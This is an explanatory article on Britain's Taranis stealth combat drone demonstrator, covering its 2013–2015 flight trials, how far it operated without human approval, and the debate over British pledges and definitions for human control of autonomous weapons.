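# The BAE Systems Taranis combat drone and the debate over autonomous weapons

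## What was Taranis, and what happened in its flight trials?

Taranis was an experimental British combat drone with a jet engine and a stealth shape. BAE Systems, the UK's largest defence company, built a single aircraft with three partner firms and the Ministry of Defence (MOD), and named it after the Celtic god of thunder. It first flew in August 2013, made its last known flights in late 2015 and never entered service. It carried no weapons, but its makers listed "full autonomy" among its technologies, and campaigners against autonomous weapons cited it as a leading British example of what they feared.

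Taranis was a technology demonstrator, an aircraft built to try out techniques, for a possible unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV). A UCAV is an aircraft designed to carry out attacks with no one on board. A government that pays for a demonstrator has not necessarily decided to buy anything further. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. With a human "in the loop", a weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it can attack unless a supervising person stops it. With the human "out of the loop", no one can approve or stop the attack.

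The tailless aircraft was about the size of a Hawk, the jet in which the Royal Air Force trains its fast-jet pilots. Owen's *The Few become none* gave its length as about 12 metres and its wingspan as 10. *UK Finally Reveals Flight Trials of Taranis UCAS*, in the trade publication AIN, noted the sawtooth edges of the undercarriage doors and the unusually large control surfaces above and below the outer wings. Sawtooth edges deflect radar waves to the side instead of straight back to the radar. The aircraft had a Rolls-Royce Adour engine, from the same family that powers the Hawk. Rolls-Royce's *Taranis* page lists it as the Mk951, while AIN listed it as the 871. The engine sat deep inside the body, with a flat "letterbox" exhaust that reduced its radar reflection and heat. Two internal bays left room for weapons.

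### Why Britain paid for it

In December 2005 Britain had no funded programme for an uncrewed combat aircraft. Ministers argued in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2005) that the country should still fund demonstrators, mainly to preserve the engineering and design skills it would need for its future aircraft fleet. They also saw a lucrative market, and wanted evidence for a decision they expected to make between 2010 and 2015 on the mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. MPs showed the same concern for industry in the Select Committee on Defence's *Thirteenth Report*. They called it vital that the ministry keep companies informed of its plans for drones, so that the companies could keep their lead in technologies where they had one.

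By this reasoning, the project could succeed even if no aircraft entered service. Gerald Howarth, the minister who unveiled Taranis, said in 2010, "It's a demonstrator. We don't know what might come out of it" (AIN 2010).

When the strategy came out, BAE's chief executive, Mike Turner, told reporters that the company had been flying autonomous vehicles "for some time under a secret programme", according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. A year later the MOD signed a £124 million contract for an eight-tonne demonstrator due to fly in 2010. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer will spearhead UK industry effort in flying 8t combat demonstrator* traced the demonstrator to two earlier BAE demonstration projects, Replica and Nightjar, and to Raven, a small tailless drone that had already flown.

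The public announcement came on 7 December 2006. BAE was the prime contractor. According to BAE Systems' *First flights of UK-built Taranis unmanned aircraft surpass all expectations* (2014), it led on stealth, systems integration and the control infrastructure, and shared the autonomy work with QinetiQ, a British defence research company. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *QinetiQ to play strategic role in United Kingdom Taranis UAV technology demonstrator* (2006) reported that QinetiQ would also provide flight-critical software. Rolls-Royce supplied the engine and exhaust. Smiths Aerospace was responsible for the electrical power system and the fuel gauges, according to Smiths Group's *Smiths Aerospace teams with BAE Systems* (2006). Smiths later became the systems division of GE Aviation, which is why some accounts list GE as the fourth partner. BAE says 250 companies had some part in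 the project.

### Delays and secrecy

Taranis first flew three years late. The Ministry of Defence unveiled the aircraft on 12 July 2010 at BAE's site at Warton in Lancashire. The ministry's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* gave 2011 as the date for flight trials, but the aircraft did not fly that year or in 2012.

Officials and BAE Systems had given reasons for delays to Taranis, so the complaint in AIN's *The British UCAS Has Flown–In Secret* (2013) that nobody had done so was not quite fair. In 2010 officials told AIN itself that the government was extending the project by a year to reduce risk further and to measure the aircraft's stealth in the air. BAE Systems' *Taranis passes the test* (2012) explained the next delay by saying that ground tests of the radar and infrared signatures had gone so well that the MOD asked for more, which moved the first flight to 2013. A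 customer may well ask for more testing after a good result, but this explanation also flatters the company, and outsiders have no way to check it.

In April 2013 Taranis made taxi runs at Warton in daylight, but the enthusiasts who gather at the airfield fence missed them. An RAF C-17 transport then carried it to a test range abroad, where it made faster taxi runs in July. It first took off at 9.08 am on Saturday 10 August, with the BAE test pilot Bob Fraser in command, and landed about 15 minutes later. A second flight followed within about a week, according to Aviation Week's *Taranis…Out of the Black*.

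Neither the ministry nor the company announced any of this. On 1 August BAE had told investors only that the aircraft was due to fly in the second half of the year. The news came out on 25 October 2013, when the MOD's written evidence to a Commons Defence Committee inquiry into remotely piloted aircraft was published. In it, the ministry mentioned that "flight trials took place in 2013". FlightGlobal noticed the remark and asked for more, but the MOD replied that further comment would be inappropriate until the trials were over. Aviation Week wrote that the ministry had revealed the flight "unwittingly".

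The flights were formally disclosed on 5 February 2014, with a briefing in London, film of the aircraft in flight and the Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. Officials still would not say where it had flown. Most reporters assumed it was Woomera, a very large range in South Australia where BAE had tested earlier drones. In April 2014 an MP, Tom Watson, asked about testing in South Australia, and the defence minister Philip Dunne withheld the locations on grounds of national security (Watson (2014), in *2014 Parliamentary Question to the Ministry of Defence*). Two years later, BAE engineers discussed the merits of Woomera at the Royal Aeronautical Society.

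France and its partners were much more open about a very similar demonstrator, the Neuron. It flew in December 2012 and went on public display at the Paris Air Show the following June, and its seven main contractors were free to discuss their work. The secrecy around Taranis was therefore a British choice rather than a requirement of building a stealth demonstrator.

### The three phases of flight trials

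BAE needed approval for each phase of flying, and approval depended on the success of the phase before.

AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described*, a report of the engineers' 2016 talk, gives the fullest account of the first trials. At this stage Taranis had a conventional test boom on its nose, a probe that samples the air ahead of the aircraft, and ordinary blade antennas that stuck out from its skin. Both spoil a stealth shape. The aircraft already carried the flush sensors that would replace the boom, and the team compared readings from the two systems before relying on the new one. They introduced flush antennas gradually.

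Otherwise they worked much as they would have with a crewed aircraft, starting from the middle of its range of speeds and heights and moving towards the edges. But with no pilot on board, they had to plan every step between test points beforehand, including how to repeat one that went wrong. They also had to allow for turns in which the aircraft's body might block the radio link to the ground. Eleven people sat in the ground station: a mission commander, a pilot, operators for the aircraft's systems and its sensor, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five specialists. The pilot could take over in a manual mode but never had to.

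The specification allowed one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, and the team met it with triplicate flight controls and duplicate hydraulics and electrical power. The figure comes from design analysis rather than flight experience, as the longest flight of 2013 lasted about an hour.

The second phase ran from late 2013 into early 2014. BAE had by then removed the boom and replaced all the antennas with what it called "signature control variants". BAE Systems' *Taranis demonstrates stealth capabilities in second phase of flight trials* (2014) also mentions a communications system that kept the aircraft in touch with its mission commander without revealing its position. The company said Taranis was "virtually invisible to radar" in this configuration. It gave no figure for the radar cross-section, the standard measure of how large an object looks to a radar, so nobody outside the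 programme can say how close to invisible the aircraft was.

This phase also included a rehearsal of a whole combat mission, which Chris Garside, a BAE engineering director, described at the Farnborough air show in July 2014. According to AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator*, the aircraft taxied out by itself, took off and flew to a search area, where it generated its own flight path, detected a target, located it and worked out an attack profile, which an operator had to approve. A simulated attack, a damage assessment, a second attack and more searching followed. The aircraft then flew out, landed automatically and taxied in. FlightGlobal added that the target detection used "representative sensors", which presumably means stand-ins for the equipment of an operational aircraft. If so, the trial tested the sequence better than it tested how well such an aircraft could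 recognise a target in war.

Little is publicly known about the third phase. In FlightGlobal's *Taranis to enter third testing phase*, an MOD officer placed it towards the end of 2015, and Pocock (2015), in *Third Series of Test Flights Completed by All-British UCAV*, reported in December that it had finished in November. AIN's account of the engineers' talk gives August 2015 instead, which appears to be a mistake. Pocock understood that a key objective was to prove a low radar cross-section, but officials would not confirm this. BAE did confirm that the aircraft flew in its stealth configuration. The engineers who spoke in 2016 did not have the MOD's permission to discuss the phase.

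BAE refused in 2014 and again in 2016 to say how many flights Taranis had made or how many hours it had flown, and no totals are available for the whole programme. By contrast, Dassault, the French company that leads the Neuron project, said in July 2014 that its aircraft had flown 50 times. At the end of the trials, Nigel Whitehead, a BAE managing director, said that Taranis had "met all its test objectives", but those objectives remained classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it did.

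### Was it armed, or supersonic?

Errors about Taranis spread easily because there is so little official information. It was not an armed aircraft in any practical sense. The attacks in its trials were simulated, and AIN understood in 2014 that the British programme had never planned to drop a weapon, whereas the Neuron was due to drop one in its next phase.

Taranis looks very unlikely to have been supersonic, despite press claims that it was. The MOD and BAE published nothing to support those claims, and disclosed only that it flew at "a variety of altitudes and speeds". Its engine comes from a subsonic trainer, and Rolls-Royce's engineers had to work to limit the performance lost by burying the engine in the body.

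Airforce Technology, an industry website, made a subtler mistake about the aircraft's range and maturity. It described the Taranis shown in July 2010 as a "fully-developed" prototype, three years before its first flight, and said a fully developed Taranis could deliver weapons to another continent. At the unveiling, the MOD had presented that range only as a hope for a later aircraft, saying Taranis would test the possibility of a UCAV that might "ultimately" strike at such distances.

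### What it cost

The price of Taranis rose from £124 million to more than £200 million, but those figures probably make the overrun look worse than it was. In 2010 officials told AIN that the government's contribution had gone from £124.5 million to £142.5 million, to pay for the extra year, and that BAE and its partners had put in another £40 million. The £143 million in news reports that year was the government's share alone. The combined total of £182.5 million is close to the £185 million that the MOD announced in 2014. On these numbers the taxpayer's share had grown by £18 million, or about 14 per cent, and most of the remaining difference was industry's money, which the first figure left out. However, Smiths had called the original £124 million a "joint" programme, so that figure may already have included some industry money.

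The third phase was an additional cost. By 2016 spending had reached just over £200 million, and another £40 million was likely, according to AIN. FlightGlobal's report on the third phase gives a figure of £202 million for the programme at its start in 2006, but reports from that year contradict this.

### What came after

In June 2016 BAE and the MOD were still discussing a fourth phase. Martin Rowe-Willcocks, BAE's head of future programmes, said the company could do more with the aircraft, and that the question was what further flying would achieve, according to Defense News' *UK considers further unmanned combat air vehicle tests* (2016). No fourth phase seems to have followed. AIN's *BAE Systems Awaits UK Combat Air Strategy* (2018) gives the flying dates as 2013 to 2015.

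An operational aircraft was more likely to come from a joint programme with France. In July 2014 Britain and France agreed on a £120 million feasibility study for a joint UCAV, the Future Combat Air System, which would draw on both Taranis and the Neuron. Trust was a problem from the start. Dassault officials had earlier said that the British could not discuss stealth with them because of an exclusive agreement with the United States, and Whitehead admitted in 2015 that neither country was ready to hand over its "crown jewels". Still, in March 2016 the governments pledged £1.5 billion for the next stage. Shephard Media's *FCAS demonstrator phase to start in 2017* described a plan for two full-scale demonstrators by 2025.

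That stage never began. The French Senate's *Take the Tempest programme into account* attributes this partly to cost, since the British in particular thought the manufacturers' proposals too expensive for a drone alone, and partly to Brexit and France's decision in July 2017 to develop a new combat aircraft with Germany. Britain responded a year later with its own crewed fighter project, the Tempest. There was also a military reason. Britain was already getting the F-35, a crewed stealth fighter, and an analyst in Defense News' *Britain flip-flops toward ISR drone but France keeps eye on combat capability* (2018) pointed out that a UCAV would duplicate it.

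In February 2019 Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, said the joint work was over, and FlightGlobal reported the official end of a project that had "failed to get off the drawing board". Mackenzie (2019) disputed this in *Conference call confusion*, reporting that the governments had cut the agreement down to technology studies but never formally terminated it, and that BAE still called it "an ongoing program". Either way, nobody built the joint demonstrator, and Britain ordered no production version of Taranis. The Brontanax, the uncrewed combat jet that BAE revealed in July 2026, came from a separate project, which Young (2026) dates to 2022 in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’*.

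## How much could Taranis do without a person?

Taranis could fly a whole mission, look for a target and plan an attack on it with nobody steering. But in the detailed accounts of its trials, a person had to give approval before it attacked. Of the three stronger claims about its autonomy, two date from the project's launch in 2006 and the third was in print by November 2010, almost three years before the aircraft first flew.

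### Where the claims came from

Mark Kane, who ran BAE Systems' autonomous systems business, said at the launch that Taranis would draw on at least ten years of research into stealth, systems integration, "control infrastructure and full autonomy". New Atlas' *England’s Taranis to be one of the largest UAVs ever* (2007) quotes him and lists what each partner would supply, with BAE and QinetiQ sharing the "full autonomy elements". In both places, "full autonomy" refers to a field of work, without specifying which decisions the aircraft would make alone. BAE kept the phrase on its own Taranis page, below a statement that the aircraft would operate "under the control of a human operator".

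Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, described a pilotless combat aircraft for the British armed forces that could deliver weapons to another continent with "almost no need for operator input", and compared it to something out of a James Bond film. New Atlas printed the remark in January 2007, but it probably dates from the contract announcement a month earlier. *Taranis un-manned combat vehicle trial approved* (4NI, 2006) reported that announcement on 7 December with other comments by Drayson. The Taranis demonstrator was never going to deliver weapons to another continent, so Drayson must have had a later aircraft in mind. Because he said "almost", his description would also fit quite well an aircraft that needed a person's permission once per attack and did everything else by itself.

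The Ministry of Defence (MOD) phrase "fully autonomous" is harder to trace. *Off the Leash* (Burt 2018), a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, attributes it to the MOD but cites a Guardian article from November 2010 rather than an MOD publication. The closest match is in the launch material, which described a planned demonstrator "based around a fully autonomous intelligent system". At the unveiling in July 2010, the MOD used weaker wording, saying that Taranis would test the possibility of an "autonomous, stealth" combat aircraft. The MOD may well have said "fully autonomous", but the quotation is second-hand.

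People in the aircraft business often used "fully autonomous" to mean only that an aircraft flew without a pilot. Airforce Technology applies the phrase to HERTI, an earlier BAE surveillance drone, and to its 2005 flight over a Scottish bay, although a mission commander was in charge of that flight. Because HERTI was built for surveillance, the phrase can't have meant that it attacked without permission. *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an article in the RAF's journal, says that widespread misuse of the word "autonomous" leads to public misconceptions and fears. The loosest language about Taranis, though, came from its makers and a government minister.

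### The design and where its software came from

BAE's project director, Christopher Allam, described the goal in a 2007 interview, AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*. Taranis was to taxi, take off, plot a course and find a target without human help. It would then contact the ground so that someone could verify the target and approve the attack. Once approved, it would attack and fly home by itself.

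From early on, the designers treated the human role as partly adjustable, an approach Allam called "variable autonomy". The operator could control the aircraft closely at some points in a mission and be "merely supervising" at others. Contact could range from occasional transmissions to a live stream of sensor data with a request for a decision, and the operator would choose the level.

Stealth was one reason to want so much autonomy. Chris Clarkson, BAE's technical director for autonomous systems, explained in The Engineer's *Out of the shadows* that an enemy can spot an aircraft when it transmits, so a drone on a sensitive mission should transmit only when it has to. It would need to avoid threats without help, and people would step in only to correct its course or authorise weapons. Seeking that authorisation could expose the aircraft, because it has to send an image of the target at about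 the moment when it most needs to stay hidden.

The autonomy software had at least two sources. One was HERTI, which according to Allam had the same software architecture as Taranis, minus the combat and targeting functions. Clarkson said that HERTI's operators gave it a three-dimensional corridor to fly along, a time by which it had to leave the corridor, and a box of airspace around the target area, and that it could operate freely within those limits. In trials at Woomera in late 2006, HERTI's imaging system also searched for targets autonomously, according to Airforce Technology.

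The other source was a QinetiQ system that let one person direct several drones. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* (2007) describes its first flight trial, in which a converted BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for a drone. An onboard computer ran "agent-based" software, which divides a job among separate programs that coordinate. The operator gave broad orders to the 1-11 and a group of simulated drones. The software then organised the group and ran its communications, sensors and weapons.

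QinetiQ next moved the controls into the cockpit of a Tornado, an RAF strike jet. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) reports that an RAF test pilot flew the Tornado while commanding the 1-11 and three simulated drones. Together they carried out a simulated attack on a moving ground target. The drones could sense possible enemies and aim their weapons, but the Tornado pilot kept the final decision to fire. A crew stayed aboard the 1-11 to monitor safety and handle take-off and landing, so the Tornado pilot commanded it only for the middle part of each flight. QinetiQ said the technology was feeding into Taranis, though it did not specify which parts. Tony Wall, who ran its air division, added that much work remained before anyone could consider such a system for operations.

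In the QinetiQ trial, as later with Taranis, the machine handled tactics and a person decided whether to fire. But the Tornado pilot had to command four drones while flying a jet, whereas Taranis had a team in a ground station for one aircraft. The pilot would presumably have had much less time to look at each target.

### What the test team described in 2016

AIN's report of the engineers' 2016 talk is the best public description of what Taranis did by itself. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, said the drone had three flight modes.

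Taranis took off, landed and did most of its flying in automatic mode, following a route of waypoints that people had set beforehand, much as an airliner does on autopilot. Each waypoint came with instructions on matters such as speed, altitude and turn radius, and the distance to the next one determined how quickly the aircraft made the change. Waypoints also governed the g-force, the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, and the raising and lowering of the wheels. The second test flight had 47 waypoints.

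Autonomous mode began and ended at waypoints planners had chosen. In between, the aircraft picked its own path inside a box of airspace while its sensor searched for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. When it found something that matched criteria the team had specified in advance, it sent an image to the ground station for the mission commander to check. It set up an attack only if the commander approved.

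In this mode, Taranis chose how to move around the box and which objects to report. People had already chosen the box, the kinds of target and the point at which the search began. Wiggall said that the aircraft "thinks for itself" in this mode, which suggests more independence than it had. He was more exact in remarks to FlightGlobal that Burt quotes, saying that it could "self-navigate within a boundary of set constraints". Air Vice-Marshal Sue Gray, an MOD official, had told Owen in 2014 that Taranis could "fly itself" but "cannot make up its own missions".

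The hardest test of autonomous mode involved "pop-up" threats. While Taranis was searching, the team would insert a threat such as a surface-to-air missile system, presumably a simulated one, to see whether the aircraft would find a way around it. Nobody could have planned that route in advance, so the aircraft had to work it out itself, but no results are public.

Manual mode was a backup for getting the aircraft home if something went wrong. The test pilots switched it on for just 90 seconds, to check that Taranis behaved as it had in the simulator. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how well the automatic flying worked, but very little about how well a pilot could have rescued the aircraft in an emergency.

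Most of the eleven people in the ground station were there because this was a flight test. Five were specialists covering the engine, flight controls, air data, fuel, and hydraulics. The range safety officer and flight test engineer would have had little to do with a combat decision. The sensor operator may have helped to examine the images, but it was the mission commander who approved or refused an attack.

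The team also rehearsed every mission plan before the aircraft flew, with the ground station connected to the real aircraft. The chief test pilot, Neil Dawson, said the first flights were "almost an anti-climax" because they were so much like the simulations. Taranis therefore showed its autonomy in missions that people had prepared thoroughly, and such preparation would not always be possible in a war.

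### One mission from start to finish

The table combines Wiggall's account with Garside's 2014 list of mission stages, as AIN reported it.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Set the waypoints, the search box and the target criteria | People, before the flight |
| 2. Departure | Taxi and take off | Aircraft, automatic mode |
| 3. Route out | Follow the waypoints to the search area | Aircraft, on a route that people chose |
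| 4. Route inside the box | Choose a path and avoid threats | Aircraft, autonomous mode |
| 5. Search | Scan the area with the sensor | Aircraft |
| 6. Recognition | Match an object to the criteria, locate it and send an image | Aircraft |
| 7. Approval | Check the image and permit or refuse an attack | Mission commander |
| 8. Attack profile | Work out how to carry out the attack | Aircraft |
| 9. Attack | Simulate the release of a weapon | Aircraft |
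| 10. Damage assessment | Report on the effect of the attack | Aircraft |
| 11. Second attack | Attack again if necessary | Aircraft, after a person authorises it |
| 12. Return | Search further, leave the box, fly home, land and taxi in | Aircraft |

The accounts differ on the order of steps 7 and 8. In Wiggall's version, the commander validated the target before Taranis set up its attack. In 2014 FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft generated an attack profile "for approval by an operator", which means the plan came before the approval. A person may have approved twice, since a BAE leaflet from before the trials lists verifying the target and authorising the simulated release as separate tasks. The order matters because a commander can judge from a picture whether a vehicle is the right target, but would also need to know the weapon and the direction of the attack to judge the risk to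 people nearby.

It is also unclear who decided that a second attack was necessary. Wiggall said the aircraft would attack again "if required and authorized", so a person had to give permission. But that person would presumably have relied on the aircraft's damage assessment.

### How good was the recognition?

It is not publicly known how much Taranis could do without a person. BAE and the ministry have released no figures for how often it recognised a target, missed one, or mistook something harmless for one. They also have not said how long a commander had to decide, how sharp the images were, or whether a commander ever refused a target during the trials.

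These numbers would show how much the system depended on the commander to screen out bad proposals, which the table above does not capture. If nine out of ten proposals were good, the commander's main problem would be staying alert enough to catch the tenth. If only one in ten was good, the commander would be doing most of the recognition, and the aircraft would be supplying little more than images and unreliable alerts.

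The trial conditions are also little help in judging what Taranis could do without a person. BAE used "representative sensors" and, for safety, flew over a "sterile area". A vehicle on an empty range is probably much easier to pick out than one in a town, where several of the same kind may be parked beside it. The attacks were simulated, so they could not show what a real attack would have hit.

Nearly everything known about the aircraft's behaviour also comes from BAE, which built Taranis and had an interest in making it sound both advanced and safe. The engineers' account still deserves more weight than the launch slogans, because they were speaking to a society of flight test specialists and gave details that make the aircraft sound less independent than BAE's publicity did.

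### Was it an autonomous weapon?

Taranis, as the engineers described it, does not meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. The aircraft played a large part in selecting the target, since the commander saw only the objects it reported. But no attack could follow until a person approved it. Taranis was unarmed, so strictly, the definition can only be applied to an armed aircraft that worked the same way.

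Removing the approval in step 7 would be enough to turn such an aircraft into an autonomous weapon, because the aircraft already did the searching and recognition before approval and the planning and simulated attack after it. It would meet the definition even if it was bad at recognising targets, because the definition does not require accuracy.

A less obvious change would have the same effect. The aircraft could send its image, wait 30 seconds and attack unless the commander objected. A human would still be on the loop, but if the commander said nothing, the machine would have selected and attacked a target without human intervention. The same would be true if a commander approved every matching vehicle in the box in advance, since the aircraft would then choose which of them to hit.

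It is uncertain how hard any of this would be to build. A BAE spokesperson told Owen that "humans would be able to programme these aircraft however they wanted", which suggests that the need for approval came from the software and operating rules rather than a physical limit. Burt goes further, writing that Taranis "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". The main support for this is a BAE manager's remark that the rules requiring a human decision could change. The remark suggests that BAE wanted to keep the option open, but it does not show that Taranis ever ran the sequence without approval, even in simulation. No published account of the trials describes such a run.

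### What if the radio link failed?

The approval step needs a working radio link, but a turn by the aircraft could block the signal, and in a war an enemy would try to jam it.

Neither BAE nor the ministry appears to have said what Taranis would do if it lost contact after finding a target but before anyone approved an attack. Wiggall's rule implies that it would not attack. It might circle until the link came back, continue searching or return to base. The BAE spokesperson said a controller could "force a landing in case of an issue", but that would normally require a link.

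The closest available evidence concerns two of BAE's earlier, smaller drones, Raven and Corax. Clarkson told The Engineer in 2007 that if either "lost communications it would continue to do its mission". That rule is sensible for a research drone with a route to fly, but with an armed aircraft it would be unclear whether "its mission" included the attack. If it did, the aircraft would become an autonomous weapon whenever the link went down.

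Losing the link after approval would cause a different problem. The commander would have approved the attack based on an image, and the aircraft might still be some way from its target. If a bus then pulled up beside the target, the commander could not withdraw permission.

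## What did ministers and BAE promise about human control of weapons?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and BAE Systems repeatedly said that people would stay in control of any combat aircraft developed from Taranis. Most of these assurances did not define "control", and the clearest one covered only the simulated attacks in the test flights. A BAE manager pointed out in 2016 that ministers could also change the rules for a later aircraft.

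### The assurances from 2010 to 2014

At Taranis's unveiling in July 2010, the Ministry of Defence said that if such systems entered service, trained military crews on the ground would control them "at all times". The statement referred to later aircraft rather than Taranis itself, and it did not mention weapons. A crew that chose the search area and could recall the aircraft would arguably control it, even if the aircraft picked its own targets.

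BAE was more exact in a leaflet from before the 2013 flights: "The Mission Commander will both verify targets and authorise simulated weapons release." None of the other early assurances named both a person and the decisions that person would make, though BAE's promise did not cover real weapons. BAE seems to have kept this promise. According to the engineers' account in AIN, Taranis set up an attack only if the commander approved.

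When the Ministry of Defence disclosed the flights in February 2014, it said Taranis would show that Britain could create a system able to carry out surveillance and strikes "under the control of a human operator". BAE used the same phrase, which describes what a future system could do with an operator in charge but does not rule out the system doing the same without one. The ministry also mentioned "full autonomy" in its announcement, but did not explain how that fitted with human control.

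Officials chose their words for drones already in service with similar care. The University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more* points out that the ministry routinely called them "remotely piloted aircraft", which emphasised the human pilot. The term suits a drone that someone flies from a distance, but it would have suited Taranis less well because nobody on the ground normally steered it.

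### The June 2016 briefing

In June 2016 BAE invited selected journalists to a briefing on its drone projects. They saw Taranis from about 15 metres away, behind a tape and through half-open hangar doors, and were not allowed to photograph or sketch it. The company confirmed that it had tested the aircraft in Australia.

The British rules of engagement, the government's orders on when and how its forces may use force, required a person to authorise each target. Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager, thought it "highly likely" that attacks by a future drone would still need a human decision, but said that "the Rules of Engagement could change". Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* attributes the second remark to unnamed executives. It also cites a report in The Times that BAE was assuming an autonomous strike capability might one day be required.

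The Ministry of Defence responded on 10 June in *Defence in the Media* (2016), its daily round-up of press coverage. It said that The Sun, The Times and the Daily Express had claimed the RAF's new drone would be able to attack "of its own accord", in case the rules changed. A spokesperson replied that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had "no intention of developing or acquiring them". The spokesperson said the operation of British weapons would "always be under human control", as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability.

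This did not fully address newspaper reports that a future aircraft might be built with the ability to attack without approval but have it switched off. The ministry did not say whether it would count such an aircraft as a fully autonomous weapon or accept one from BAE. The promise of human control was broader than the promise about autonomous weapons, but it concerned how Britain would operate its weapons. Britain could keep that promise and still own an aircraft able to attack without approval, as long as it never used that ability.

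BAE's position was less sinister than the headlines suggested, because a company that hopes to sell an aircraft years later has to guess what its customers will want. Writing software that can accommodate different rules is an obvious way to prepare for that uncertainty.

### What each promise covered, and who could change it

The promise in BAE's leaflet covered how the test team would operate an unarmed demonstrator. BAE and the MOD could have agreed on a different procedure for another set of flights, and the promise no longer applied once Taranis stopped flying in 2015.

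The 2010 assurance about military crews covered how Britain would operate an aircraft it had not yet ordered. A later government could buy an aircraft designed for looser human control, or keep the same aircraft and loosen the rules of engagement. The public would be less likely to notice a change in the rules, because Britain keeps the detailed rules secret.

The 2016 pledge covered which weapons Britain would develop or acquire. It was government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so ministers could revise it without a vote. It did not obviously prevent BAE from researching autonomous attack with its own money or for a foreign customer, although the company would need a government licence to export a weapon.

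Marrison's remark was compatible with all of these promises. He was talking about the government's rules, and BAE could not guarantee that they would stay the same.

### What Britain meant by "autonomous"

The pledge not to acquire "fully autonomous" weapons ruled out much less than most readers would have assumed. In doctrine published in 2011 and again in 2017, the MOD reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, take in their surroundings and choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry called a system "automated" if it followed set rules in response to its sensors, however complicated the rules were.

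Suppose a commander wants to protect a flight of helicopters from air defences in a valley. A system that understood this intent might leave one battery alone because it had run out of missiles, or decide that jamming a radar would be enough. Taranis worked at a much lower level, reporting whatever matched criteria people had given it.

An armed version of Taranis that attacked every target that matched its criteria without human approval would meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. But under the British doctrine it would be an automated weapon, because it would still be following rules, so Britain could have bought it without breaking its pledge on autonomous weapons. The separate promise of human control might still have ruled it out, depending on whether setting the box and the criteria counted as control.

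The ministry set the bar so high because it expected that, as computers and sensors improved, people would describe many complicated systems as autonomous when these were only following instructions, and it wanted to keep the two apart. Someone who knows the rules of an automated system should also be able to predict what it will do. The distinction is reasonable for engineers but less reassuring for a weapon that searches for targets, because someone who knows the rule is "attack anything that matches" still can't predict what the sensor will match on a crowded road.

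Burt reported in 2018 that critics had accused the ministry of "sleight of hand" for defining autonomous weapons differently from other governments and institutions, and he recommended that Britain bring its definition into line with theirs. The ministry had stated in its 2017 doctrine that fully autonomous weapons, as it defined them, did not exist and were unlikely to in the near future, so the pledge restricted Britain very little at the time.

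The ministry also said that Britain had no intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) asked whether this was still official policy, after a defence review that promised heavy spending on AI. This wording avoids the argument about what a machine understands, but a chain of command includes the officer who launches the aircraft and sets its search area, so one could argue that a person had intervened even if nobody ever looked at the target.

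### From the 2022 policy to 2026

In June 2022 the MOD published a Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy no longer relied on the word "autonomous". It ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording brought the description of the weapons themselves much closer to the Red Cross definition.

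But the ministry then explained that such involvement could mean supervising the system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. In the second case, a person could choose the area and the target criteria, and an armed aircraft could then attack any match inside that area. Whether the ministry would accept that for a particular aircraft depends on what it considers appropriate to the context. The 2022 policy is clearer than the older pledge about which weapons it covers, but it is less strict than BAE's leaflet about what a person has to do.

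There is a serious case for this flexibility on ships, where a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and could be killed if they had to approve every shot. The case seems weaker for an aircraft searching for vehicles on land, where there is usually more time and a greater chance that civilians are nearby.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Burt argued that the strategy put safeguards second. He quoted its aim to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and its warning against "self-imposed limitations" that might soon be out of date. He also doubted that human supervision was worth much in practice. As air defence systems became more automated, he wrote, their operators turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, and he listed two Patriot missile attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 among the resulting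 failures. These cases show that having a person present doesn't guarantee a good decision, but they are an imperfect guide to a drone that can wait for an operator's answer, because they involved defensive systems working at great speed.

At a Lords hearing recorded in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Grocott said that members had come across several definitions of autonomous weapons, and that countries could hardly reach an agreement about them without knowing what they were talking about. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and campaigner, thought the key factor was "delegation of the decision to kill". Paddy Walker, a former army officer who studies these weapons, was less concerned about precise wording. He worried that a commander might have control "up top" while functions deeper in the weapon had effects the commander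 could not foresee.

Richard Moyes, who runs the weapons policy group Article 36, offered the definition that is easiest to apply to Taranis. He asked whether a weapon's sensors determine specifically where and when it applies force. In the Taranis trials they did not, because the commander had to approve the attack after the sensors found a match. Without that requirement, the sensors would have determined where and when force was applied, whether or not the software understood anyone's intentions.

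Moyes did not want to ban everything that met his definition, which also covers missile defences that Britain and its allies already rely on. He accepted that these were effectively controlled, and said his concern grew as a weapon searched a larger area for longer and used more complex descriptions of its targets, because its user would find it harder to predict what it would hit. For an aircraft like Taranis, the size of the search area, the length of the search and the target criteria would therefore matter as much as whether it met the definition.

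In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, arguing that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated in a fast-moving field and hinder international talks. Britain therefore has a rule about human involvement but no official definition of an autonomous weapon.

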